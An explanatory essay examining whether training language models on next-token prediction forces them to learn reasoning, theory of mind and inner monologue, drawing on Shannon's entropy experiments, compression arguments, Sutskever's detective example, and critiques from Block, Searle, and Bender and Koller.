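# Does predicting the next token force language models to reason, track other minds and think to themselves?

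## What is next-token prediction, and what could it force a model to learn?

Next-token prediction is the task on which developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The model receives the start of a text and estimates what comes next, and training adjusts it to improve its estimates. Models that begin this way go on to write software and prove theorems. Some researchers argue that people should have expected this, because writers reason, keep track of what others think and talk to themselves as they write, so a program that predicts their writing well enough would have to do something similar. Judging that argument requires knowing how prediction quality is measured and how a wrong prediction changes the model.

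### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of a word. Each model has a fixed list of tokens. The list for Instella-MoE, an openly documented model, has 128,896 entries (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026, *Instella-MoE Technical Report*). Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token on the list, and the probabilities add up to 1. Each run from input to output is called a forward pass and yields one prediction. To generate text, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again.

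The training text already exists, so we can check each prediction against the true next token. The loss on that token is $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. The loss is 1 bit if the model gave the true token 50%, 2 bits at 25%, about 10 bits at 0.1%, and zero at 100%. The cross-entropy loss on a text is the average over all its tokens, and lower is better.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 1/16 after "I", then gives "like" 1/4 and "chocolate" 1/64. The costs are 4, 2 and 6 bits, and the loss is their average, 4 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here $2^4 = 16$: on average the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 16 equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is just another name for the loss.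 (Many papers use natural logarithms, which turns 4 bits into about 2.77 and leaves the perplexity at 16.)

The bits are more than a figure of speech. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, shows that a text's total cost is the smallest number of bits that can store it for someone who has the same model, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. Greene tried this with the Qwen3 family of models on English news from 2026, published a year after the models' release so that they were unlikely to have seen it. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, and the standard compression program gzip got the news down to about 3.0. The smallest Qwen3 model needed 0.80 and the largest tested needed 0.60. (These figures leave out the size of the models themselves, which is far larger than the text.)

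No model's loss on new text can fall below a certain minimum, which is above zero because much of what people write can't be predicted with certainty. For example, nobody can know which telephone number follows "call me on". A near-perfect predictor is one whose loss is close to that minimum. Nobody knows exactly what the minimum is for human writing.

Loss figures from different developers can rarely be compared directly, because developers split text into tokens differently and use different data (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). Measuring loss in bits per byte, as Greene does, corrects for the difference in tokens but not the difference in data. Whether the test text is new to the model also matters. OpenAI's published figures, for example, come from a fixed sample of its own code that it held out from training (Cotra, Denain and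 Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026).

### How the loss changes the network

A network computes its probabilities using a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Instella-MoE, for example, has 16 billion. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training then repeats the same steps. The network predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and a program computes the loss. For each parameter, the program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. It then uses a method called gradient descent, which moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

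The network produces a raw score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities. With natural logarithms, the slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is $p - 1$ for the true token and $p$ for every other token, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. So if the true token had a probability of 0.25, the update pushes its score up with a strength of 0.75 and pushes the other scores down with a combined strength of 0.75, mostly on the wrong tokens that the model had rated highest. The loss has no explicit penalty for wrong tokens. As *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) explains, they lose probability because the total has to stay at 1. The push weakens as the true token's probability approaches 1, so training makes only small corrections where the model already predicts well.

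The correction passes back from the output through the layers, adjusting each parameter in the direction that makes the true token more likely. Suppose part of the network has by chance begun to represent, weakly, whether a quotation is still open. This makes closing quotation marks easier to predict and lowers the loss a little, so gradient descent strengthens that part, even though nobody decided that the model should keep track of quotations. In the argument, "pressure" means only that gradient descent tends to strengthen any internal computation that lowers the average loss.

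Next-token prediction can also train a model to compute things that only help it predict much later tokens. When the network processes a token, it uses what it computed at earlier ones, so training uses an error late in a paragraph to correct the computation done near the start as well. If working something out in the first sentence improves a prediction fifty words later, training will favour it for that reason.

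However, a model may not learn every skill that would improve its predictions. The loss is an average over tokens, so a skill that reduces the loss by 2 bits on one token in a hundred lowers the average by only 0.02 bits, and it uses network capacity that could lower the loss in other ways. Gradient descent also adjusts the network's current weights in small steps, so it may never reach a computation that helps only once all of its parts are in place.

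A model could predict its training text by memorizing it instead of learning skills. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) explains that a network able to represent any function would reach the lowest possible loss on its training text by copying the text's own statistics. For each string, it would find every exact occurrence and report how often each token came next. Such a table would be useless for a string that never occurred in the text. Instella-MoE could not store the table anyway, because its pretraining covered 7.1 trillion tokens, about 440 per parameter. The network has to learn something more compact than the text, which may or may not count as reasoning.

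### From base model to chatbot

A finished chatbot has also had a good deal of training beyond next-token prediction. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from web text and academic papers. Midtraining then used 100 billion tokens the team selected to improve code, mathematics and general knowledge, and a third stage used long documents. All three stages used next-token prediction, and together they took about 47 of the roughly 56 days the team spent on its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

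The remaining nine days or so went to post-training, which is all the training done afterwards. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. This is still next-token prediction, as *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) notes, but on curated dialogues in which an assistant answers well. Preference tuning then shifts the model towards the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning uses no reference text. The model writes a whole answer, a grader scores it, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a second model trained on human ratings, or a program that checks whether a sum is correct. After enough of this training, the model's probabilities no longer estimate what a human writer would put next.

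When a chatbot reasons well, the ability may not come from next-token prediction. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, a measure of next-token prediction error, does not depend on reinforcement learning. He compared that loss with scores on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. If o3 solves a logic puzzle that GPT-4o can't, better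 next-token prediction is a poor explanation, because the two models had nearly the same loss before post-training.

Much of the ability may still have come from next-token prediction. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the training of reasoning models as "unlocking" a capability that pretrained models already had.

The cleaner evidence comes from base models, meaning models that have had only pretraining. They are hard to test because a base model given a question may continue with a second question, as an exam paper would, which tells the tester little about whether it could have answered the first. Some models called "base" have also had more than pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and written-out reasoning into the midtraining data of Olmo 3 Base to prepare it for post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026)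 reports that midtraining is now a normal part of building frontier models, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes its purpose as instilling habits, such as checking and backtracking, that reinforcement learning can later amplify. A "base" model that checks its own work may therefore have learned to do so from examples chosen to teach it. Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE both come with a saved copy from each training stage, so researchers can test these models as they were before midtraining.

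### Reasoning, theory of mind and inner monologue

People use all three terms loosely, and the argument is only testable if they have fixed meanings.

Reasoning here means reaching an answer through intermediate results, each used to reach the next, by a procedure that also works on unfamiliar cases. For example, a reader who learns that Priya is taller than Tom, and Tom is taller than Lena, can work out who is shortest without knowing any of them. To test a model, researchers can change the names or reverse a comparison and check that the answer changes exactly when it should. A model that has only memorized the answer to a well-known puzzle will tend to repeat it even after they alter the puzzle.

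Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and know, and to predict their behaviour from it. The classic test is the false-belief task. In one version, Maya leaves her keys in a drawer and goes out, and Jon moves them to a basket. When Maya comes back and looks for her keys, a model with this ability should give "drawer" a higher probability than "basket". In a second version, Maya watches Jon move the keys, so "basket" should get the higher probability. Both versions are necessary because a model that always favours the first place mentioned would pass the first version.

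"Inner monologue" is the least clearly defined of the three terms. In people it means speech to oneself, but writers apply it to models in two different senses. The first is chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, an online bibliography, collects research on this kind of written reasoning. Each written token becomes part of the input for the next forward pass, so the text works as a scratchpad. The second sense is silent reasoning, meaning multi-step computation inside the network that never appears as text. One can test for it by requiring the model to answer immediately, without writing any steps. Silent reasoning need not involve words, so "monologue" is a questionable name for it.

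None of these definitions mentions consciousness. A model could pass every one of these tests whether or not it experiences anything.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The statement that prediction "forces" a model to reason combines several claims. The requirement claim is that a near-perfect predictor of human text would need a given skill, such as reasoning. Its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone ever builds such a predictor. The learning claim is that models do learn the skill when trained at a feasible scale. The requirement claim could be true and the learning claim false if the tokens that call for reasoning were so rare that training ended while the model was still making easier reductions in its prediction error by improving on grammar, facts and style.

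The likeness claim is the stronger claim that the learned skill works the way it does in people. If a network reliably added long numbers by a procedure no person has ever used, for example, the learning claim could be true and the likeness claim false.

The learning claim doesn't depend on the requirement claim either. A model might learn to reason because reasoning is a compact way to predict, even though a much larger network could have reached the same loss by other means. The answers may also differ from skill to skill. Text often shows the steps of a calculation, but people don't write down most of what they say to themselves, so evidence that prediction teaches arithmetic is weak evidence about whether it teaches anything like an inner voice.

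## Why might predicting text require reasoning?

Set out in steps, the argument that prediction requires reasoning goes like this:

1. What people write next often depends on something they have worked out, such as the answer to a sum, or on what they think another person knows.
2. A near-perfect predictor uses everything in the earlier text that bears on the next token, including these dependencies.
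3. Some of the cases are new, so the predictor can't have stored the answer, and no shortcut predicts them as well as working the answer out.
4. Therefore a near-perfect predictor of human text must be able to work such answers out.

That conclusion is the requirement claim. The learning claim also assumes that training at a feasible scale gets close enough to perfect prediction for the requirement to apply. Most of the disagreement is about this assumption.

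### Guessing the next letter

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated how much information a letter of English carries. He began with frequency tables. Someone who knows nothing about English needs $\log_2 27 = 4.76$ bits for each symbol (26 letters and a space). Knowing how common each symbol is reduces this to 4.03 bits, knowing which pairs are common reduces it to 3.32, and knowing which triples are common reduces it to about 3.1. Word frequencies reduce it to about 2.14. Nobody had tables for longer strings, so Shannon turned to people, who already know much of what such tables would contain.

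A volunteer guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and was told the right letter after each miss. In one passage, the volunteer guessed 89 of 129 symbols correctly. Most of the misses came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could have continued in several ways. In a second version, the volunteer kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of tries. The first guess was correct for 79 of 102 symbols. In samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, showing more of the preceding text raised the share of correct first guesses from 47% with three letters visible to 80% with a hundred.

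To turn guesses into bits, Shannon imagined that the volunteer had an identical twin who would always make the same guesses in the same order. The twin could rebuild the whole passage given only the number of tries each letter took, so the list of those numbers contains as much information as the passage. The list is mostly 1s, so it takes little space to store. If $q_i$ is the share of letters that took $i$ tries, the information per letter is at most $-\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$. Shannon also derived a lower bound, $\sum_i i(q_i - q_{i+1})\log_2 i$, which holds for an ideal guesser. With a hundred letters of context, the upper bound was 1.3 bits per letter and the lower bound was 0.6.

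People predict English much better than tables of letter or word frequencies do, but this doesn't show that they reason to do it. Shannon credits their familiarity with words, idioms, clichés and grammar. A hundred letters is also only a sentence or two, which leaves little room for a chain of inference.

### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

Shannon's twin is already a compression scheme, since the list of tries takes less room than the text. Computers use a neater method called arithmetic coding, which works with any predictor. The program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all the possible tokens, giving each a share equal to its predicted probability. The true token's share becomes the new interval, which the program divides again for the next token. In Raschka's example, a model gave "really", "like" and "chocolate" probabilities of 1/16, 1/4 and 1/64,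 so the interval shrinks to 1/4,096 of its original width. The program then stores a number that identifies the final interval. This takes about 12 binary digits, because $2^{12} = 4{,}096$, and 12 bits is also the total loss on those three words. To recover the text, a second program runs the same model, finds the token whose share contains the stored number, writes it down and repeats the process within that share.

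Conversely, a compressor that stores a text in $L$ bits in effect assigns that text a probability of $2^{-L}$, so improving the compression also improves the prediction.

Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist, proposed using this as a test of machine intelligence. His one-page poster *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* appeared in a 1999 conference proceedings, according to Mahoney's *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*. A later essay gives the reasoning at more length. There Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, connects compression with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Suppose a program could compute $P(s)$, the probability that people would produce any given string $s$. A conversation is also a string, so for a question $q$ the program could compute the probability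 of each answer $a$:

$$P(a \mid q) = \frac{P(qa)}{P(q)}$$

If the machine draws its replies from these probabilities, they have the same distribution as a person's, so the judge cannot tell the two apart. Mahoney's proof assumes that the judge and the human contestant use language in exactly the same way. Without that assumption, the test is easier for the machine, because a judge who expects people to differ will attribute some odd answers to ordinary variation.

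Mahoney answers the objection that people are intelligent yet very bad at compressing files by separating compression into two tasks. The first is telling likely strings from unlikely ones, such as "roses are red" from "roses are rod", which people do very well. The second is assigning codes that a second party can reproduce exactly. People fail at this because their estimates are noisy and change as they learn, but it is the easy part for a computer.

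Mahoney's argument describes what an ideal compressor could do but doesn't explain how to get one. He called it an open question whether a program could learn a good enough model from unlabelled text alone. On the dissertation page, he estimated that a solution would take between $10^8$ and $10^{10}$ characters of training text. Instella-MoE's 7.1 trillion tokens are more than 700 times the top of that range, even counting each token as one character.

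### What is left when the easy patterns are gone

Mahoney's version includes little about what a model would learn on the way to the limit. The writer Gwern Branwen described this in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors. Branwen calls the argument the "pretraining thesis" and follows an imaginary model as its loss falls.

| What the model has picked up | Bits per character |
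| --- | --- |
| Nothing (all 256 values of a byte equally likely) | 8 |
| How common each letter is, and how often spaces come | about 5 |
| Which words exist, plurals, punctuation | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to turn up together | just under 3 |
| Enough word order for sentences to mean something | about 2 |
| Passages that sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
| A person's predictions | about 0.7 |

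The numbers are illustrative. Branwen took them from experience with small networks that predicted one character at a time.

The early improvements are large because the model can practice them on every character. Later ones are tiny. Branwen compares "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream" with the same sentence using "he" instead of "she". A model that can't connect names with pronouns gives each pronoun a probability of 50%, which adds 1 bit to its loss. Learning the connection removes almost all of that bit, but the sentence is 73 characters long, so the improvement is only about 0.014 bits per character, and most sentences don't contain such a choice. Branwen estimates that rarer mistakes, such as describing someone as alive and ten sentences later as dead, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

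So as the loss falls, a growing share of what remains comes from cases that require thought, such as whether ice cream in a freezer will melt or freeze, or which sentence would move an essay towards its conclusion. Branwen's example for theory of mind is a dinner at which a dozen people scheme for power as they talk. Suppose that Anna has secretly read a will, and Ben, who thinks that nobody has, announces that the house will be his. Anna's next word might be "Congratulations" or "Actually", depending on whether she wants Ben to find out what she knows. When a plot depends on a secret like this, a model that keeps track of who knows what can put more probability on the right word, and so get a lower loss, than a model that doesn't.

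Branwen argues that a model couldn't simply memorize all such cases because it would run out of room. Memorizing takes less space at first, since a network can probably store tens of thousands of worked additions in the space that a general method for addition would take. But there are about 8.1 billion ways to add two five-digit numbers, and the text of the internet contains sums of every length. If the network kept storing answers, it would eventually fill up, and at some point the most compact way to predict sums is to do the addition. Strictly, only a predictor of limited size has to reason, since an unlimited lookup table could manage without reasoning. How far real models get by on memory and surface patterns is a separate, empirical question.

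Branwen suggests that a model would have to count as understanding everything if its loss were below 0.7 and it predicted every string as well as a person could. The first condition is much weaker than the second. The largest Qwen3 model Greene tested scored 0.60 bits per byte on fresh news, and it plainly doesn't understand everything. An average loss can't establish the second condition, because a model may predict names and stock phrases better than a person does but puzzles worse. The comparison with people is rough in any case, because Shannon's volunteers saw at most a hundred letters and a language model can use far more.

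### The detective's last page

The most familiar example of this argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time. On the last page of a detective novel, the detective gathers everyone together and announces that the culprit's name is... To predict the next word well, a reader has to have followed the plot. Sutskever gave an early version of the example in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). He repeated it in March 2023 in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, recorded the day after OpenAI released GPT-4 (NVIDIA, *AI Opener*, 2023).

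Sutskever gave no figures, but suppose there are six suspects. A reader with no idea who did it gives each a probability of 1/6, so the loss on the culprit's name is $\log_2 6 = 2.58$ bits. A reader who has followed the clues and gives the real culprit 90% has a loss of 0.15 bits, which is 2.43 bits lower. But a reader who is 90% sure should be wrong one time in ten, and if the other five suspects share the remaining 10% equally, the loss on each miss is 5.64 bits. Over many novels, this reader's average loss is about 0.70 bits, which is about 1.88 bits lower than the first reader's.

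This supports the argument, because solving the mystery lowers the loss. Partial progress lowers it too. In the 2022 interview, Sutskever imagined a system that narrows the suspects down to two or three, and going from six suspects to three lowers the loss by 1 bit. Gradient descent could therefore strengthen the skill well before the model has fully learned it.

By the same arithmetic, the pressure to reason is weak. Averaged over a novel of, say, 100,000 tokens, a reduction of 2.43 bits is about 0.00002 bits per token, and almost any improvement in spelling, grammar or general knowledge would lower the average by more. The training update on the name itself is strong, because the model gave the correct token a probability of only 1/6. But the most direct way to make "Hartley" more likely on the last page of one particular novel is to memorize that Hartley did it. Training develops an ability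 to weigh clues only if the same internal computation helps with many different mysteries, and detective novels are a small part of the training text.

Readers can often guess the culprit from the conventions of the genre, without weighing any clues. If convention alone lets a model give the right name a probability of 40%, its loss on the name is 1.32 bits, and solving the mystery would reduce that by only 1.17 bits. But this calculation covers only one word. A model that has worked out who could have been in the library at nine o'clock will also be better at predicting the alibis, the slips and the detective's questions, and the same ability would help with court reports, medical case notes and debugging threads. The total gain depends on how much of the training text calls for the same kind of inference, which has to be measured.

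Sutskever used the example to argue for "understanding", while Huang said that naming the murderer takes a fair amount of reasoning and then asked how a model could learn to reason. In the transcript edited by Thompson (2023), *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever answered cautiously that reasoning was poorly defined and that the models were not yet as good at it as at other things. He said that asking them to think out loud helped, and that it remained to be seen how far the basic network would go. He had also conceded to Clearer Thinking that understanding is a nebulous idea, and said that prediction is attractive because researchers can measure it.

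### Predicting a writer can be harder than being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that predicting human text can require more ability than the people who wrote it had. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves, as in "8633, 89, 97". The person who made the list picked two primes and multiplied them. A model reading from left to right sees 8633 first and has to find its factors to predict the next number. It would only have to multiply if the primes came first. Factoring takes some work when the primes are small. When they have several hundred digits each, a computer can multiply them in a fraction of a second, but no published method can recover them from the product in any practical amount of time.

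Mahoney's essay gives the similar example of a billion zeros encrypted with the key "foobar". One line is enough to describe the file, but it looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how it was made. A compressor could shrink it only by guessing the key or breaking the cipher.

Yudkowsky also gives less exotic examples. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which the scientists themselves may not have been able to foresee. A writer may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict word by word. People also make mistakes, and to lower its loss a model must predict which mistake this particular writer will make, rather than just be error-prone in general. That can take more knowledge than the writer has. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues similarly in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021) that a large part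 of predicting text is working out what the current writer doesn't know. This is some of the best support for the idea that prediction requires theory of mind. It also means that a wrong answer from a base model is weak evidence that it couldn't have given the right one.

Yudkowsky is right about how much ability perfect prediction would require, but we can infer little from this about any actual model. One reader replied with a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so by that standard the game is extraordinarily hard. Yet a program that wins a third of its games, as it would by guessing at random, has learned nothing of interest. Another reader pointed out that a predictor with limited capacity would do better to use it on text where a modest effort improves the prediction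 than to waste it on random errors or lists of random numbers.

The two sides also disagree about whether models would end up thinking as people do. Yudkowsky concludes that this would be surprising, since prediction is a different and harder task than being a person. The second reader thinks either outcome is possible. If someone makes a systematic mistake, such as always forgetting to carry the 1, the simplest way to predict their answers may be to follow the same faulty procedure.

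Sutskever has defended the related idea that prediction could take models past human performance. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that one could ask a sufficiently capable network what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists. To answer well, the network would have to extrapolate beyond the writers it learned from, and low loss on their text doesn't guarantee that it can.

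### From the limit to the next model

Branwen set out the pretraining thesis but admitted to never having found it convincing before GPT-3. It seemed too much like a magic trick. Computer scientists know many methods that solve intelligence in theory. One is AIXI, an idealized agent that assumes its world is run by the shortest program consistent with everything it has observed. Nobody can run AIXI, because finding that program is not computable. Prediction might also have worked only in theory. Perhaps the signal from reasoning was so faint that learning from it would take more text than exists. Perhaps the networks were the wrong design and would stop improving early, or would keep learning facts forever without learning anything deeper.

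GPT-3 itself changed Branwen's mind. It could pick up new tasks from a few examples, and its loss had kept falling as the earlier trend predicted. But this is an observation about one model, and the trend describes only the loss. The formula Branwen used makes the loss proportional to $C^{-0.048}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, so a thousand times as much computation multiplies the loss by $1000^{-0.048} \approx 0.72$, a reduction of 28%. We can't tell from the formula which skills come with that reduction. Branwen asked what a further improvement of about this size would bring and answered, "I don't know."

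nostalgebraist built an objection on exactly this gap. The post grants that loss will keep falling as developers spend more, that it might fall all the way to the minimum, and that a model at the minimum would have a large share of all human abilities. (If it couldn't write a textbook on some obscure branch of mathematics, it would be paying extra bits whenever it read one.) What nostalgebraist rejects is the step from there to the next few models. If the abilities people care about need ten times more computation, the argument matters a great deal. If they need $10^{100}$ times more, it has no practical consequence, and the argument about the limit is equally sound in both cases. In an extreme version, nearly everything we would call intelligence sits in the last sliver of loss, in differences so small that researchers would need vastly larger test sets just to detect them. The detective's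 0.00002 bits suggests that this worry is not far-fetched.

The same post also contains a counterargument. The loss is logarithmic, so doubling the probability of the true token always reduces the loss by 1 bit, whether the probability rises from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 100%. A model can therefore gain as much from improving slightly on a difficult kind of text as from perfecting an easy one. nostalgebraist inferred from this that larger models would get a little better at everything at once. Rare skills would then start to improve long before the loss reached its minimum, although "a little better" might not amount to much.

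In the post, nostalgebraist also forecast that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, was not. Models that prove theorems show that this was wrong. (nostalgebraist had already stopped endorsing some of the post's claims by the time it was published.) The failed forecast doesn't refute the objection, because some of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Answering the objection requires measuring what models gain as their loss falls.

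The argument establishes the requirement claim for predictors small enough to build. A near-perfect predictor of that size would have to reason and keep track of what people believe wherever the text depends on either. For the learning claim, the argument gives a reason to expect some pressure toward these abilities, but no way to tell whether that pressure is strong enough. It doesn't support the likeness claim, because it requires only that the predictor arrive at the right probabilities, by whatever method.

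Predicting what a character says may require reasoning, but not necessarily an inner monologue. If a character thinks for a minute and then says "No", a good predictor has to anticipate the "No", which may mean working through whatever the character was considering. It doesn't have to do so in words, in the same order, or in anything resembling a voice.

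## Could surface patterns and memory predict text just as well?

The argument that prediction requires reasoning holds only if no shortcut handles new cases as well as working out the answer. A model might predict text well enough by remembering it or by combining common word patterns. Some critics go further and say that even excellent prediction would involve no understanding, because a model trained on text is given only written symbols.

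### Too many sentences to store

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It would pass the Turing test, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. A similar table that stored probabilities would predict text perfectly without reasoning.

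The usual reply is that nobody could build the table. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{94}$, sequences of 20 tokens. A large training set has about $10^{13}$ tokens, so it contains at most about $10^{13}$ sequences of that length, one starting at each token.

This comparison is a little unfair, since nearly all of the $10^{94}$ sequences are gibberish. Greene's best compression result, 0.60 bits per byte, allows a better estimate. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 2.4 bits per token, or 48 bits for 20 tokens, which is enough to distinguish $2^{48}$, or about $3 \times 10^{14}$, continuations. That is about 30 times the number of sequences in the training text, and it counts only the ways one particular article might continue. Covering an hour's conversation of, say, 10,000 tokens would take more than $10^{7{,}000}$ entries.

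In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Rothschild (2024) also argues that there isn't enough training data in the world for models to work by copying. Rothschild adds that even a model that repeated stored passages would have to choose the right one for a new question, which can require hard inference.

Block knew that the machine was physically impossible. He needed only its logical possibility to show that intelligence depends on how a machine arrives at its answers. The counting reply doesn't refute that conclusion, but it does show that no predictor we could build can rely on stored passages alone.

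### Between a table and reasoning

A model could still store short patterns and combine them. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has only 2.5 billion pairs, so a network with 16 billion parameters has room for a number for each pair. Suppose it has to continue "The detective opened the". One pattern raises the scores of nouns after "the", another raises "door" and "letter" after "opened the", and a third raises "file" when "detective" is nearby. By adding up the scores, the network can get sensible probabilities for a sentence that nobody has written before, without looking the sentence up or working anything out through intermediate results.

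Blending can produce right answers to questions that seem to require reasoning. Given "Priya is taller than Tom, and Tom is taller than Lena", a model that picks the last name mentioned will correctly say that Lena is the shortest. It will still be right if we change all the names, but not if we swap the order of the comparisons or reverse their direction.

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Bender and Koller describe two tests on which BERT, an early Google language model, relied on surface patterns. BERT scored surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the questions so that single words no longer revealed the answers. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on how many words the sentences shared. When researchers wrote examples in which shared words were misleading,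 it did significantly worse than chance.

Shannon's experiments showed that very short patterns aren't enough to predict text as well as people do. But modern networks can combine patterns over thousands of words. We can't work out by arithmetic how well they could predict text that way, so researchers have to study the models.

### Tracing answers back to the training text

If a model answers a question from memory, the training documents that contain the answer should have had an unusually large effect on its reply. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) tests for this effect in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

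The direct method would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see how the reply changes, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. The researchers instead used influence functions, which estimate the change from the finished model. If $f$ is the log-probability of the reply and $L(x)$ is the loss on document $x$, the influence of the document is

$$I(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(x)$$

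Each $\nabla$ is a list of slopes, one for every parameter. $H$ describes how the slopes of the overall training loss change as the parameters change, and so how strongly the rest of the data limits those changes. Roughly, a document gets a high score if training on it a little more would make the reply more likely.

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. The team chose types of problem that the models got right at least 80% of the time, and had the models write out their steps. It then ranked 5 million pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on each reply.

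For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the reasoning questions, the team found it twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. Some answers were in the sample, but in documents that had little influence. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, a search found the answer to one of the steps in documents outside the top 500.

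The documents that did rank highly often showed how to do the same kind of problem. Code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One example was a JavaScript function that divides the difference in $y$ by the difference in $x$. A document's influence on one slope question also predicted its influence on the others, as we would expect if the model applied one method to different numbers. This relationship was mostly absent for factual questions and for control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning.

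This is good evidence against retrieval, but it has gaps. The team could examine only a sample of the pretraining text, so the documents that mattered most for reasoning may have been too rare to appear in it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so relevant. A model may also have seen "7 − 4 = 3" so often that no single copy matters much, though that is less plausible for slopes, which depend on four numbers. The calculation left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and all of the fine-tuning data. Finally, the problems were easy and had a standard method. A model that has learned to put numbers into a formula satisfies part of the definition of reasoning, but it may fail when no familiar formula fits.

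*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning data and found that difficult mathematics problems and easy programming problems improved reasoning in both fields. This transfer between fields is hard to explain if models only store answers.

Other researchers tested cause and effect more directly by changing the training data. They first trained networks on procedural data, meaning sequences that a simple algorithm generates and that have no subject matter to memorize. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that particular kinds of procedural data improved particular algorithmic skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that a short warm-up on procedural data also improved later pretraining on ordinary language, code and mathematics. So next-token prediction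 can teach a network reusable procedures when the data consist of little else. These experiments don't show how much of the same learning happens on ordinary web text, where a network can improve its predictions more easily by learning facts and style.

### The octopus on the cable

A model might follow procedures correctly without knowing what any of its words refer to. The philosopher John Searle illustrated this idea in 1980 with the Chinese room. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering written Chinese questions by following rules in a library of books. The answers are fluent, but the person doesn't understand them. A common reply is that the whole system of person, rules and books understands Chinese. Searle responded that the person could memorize all the rules and still not understand a word.

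Whether Searle is right hardly matters for prediction. He assumes that the rules produce good answers, and rules that produce the right answer about who is shortest in an unfamiliar story must compare the heights somehow. So there could be reasoning in the room even without understanding.

Bender and Koller reject Searle's assumption and argue that a system trained only on text could not give such good answers. They define "form" as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. They define "meaning" as the relation between those forms and what people use them to communicate, which concerns something outside language. A language model is trained only on forms, so in their view it has nothing to learn that relation from.

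They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is excellent at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in response to similar messages. Later, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus can't help because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

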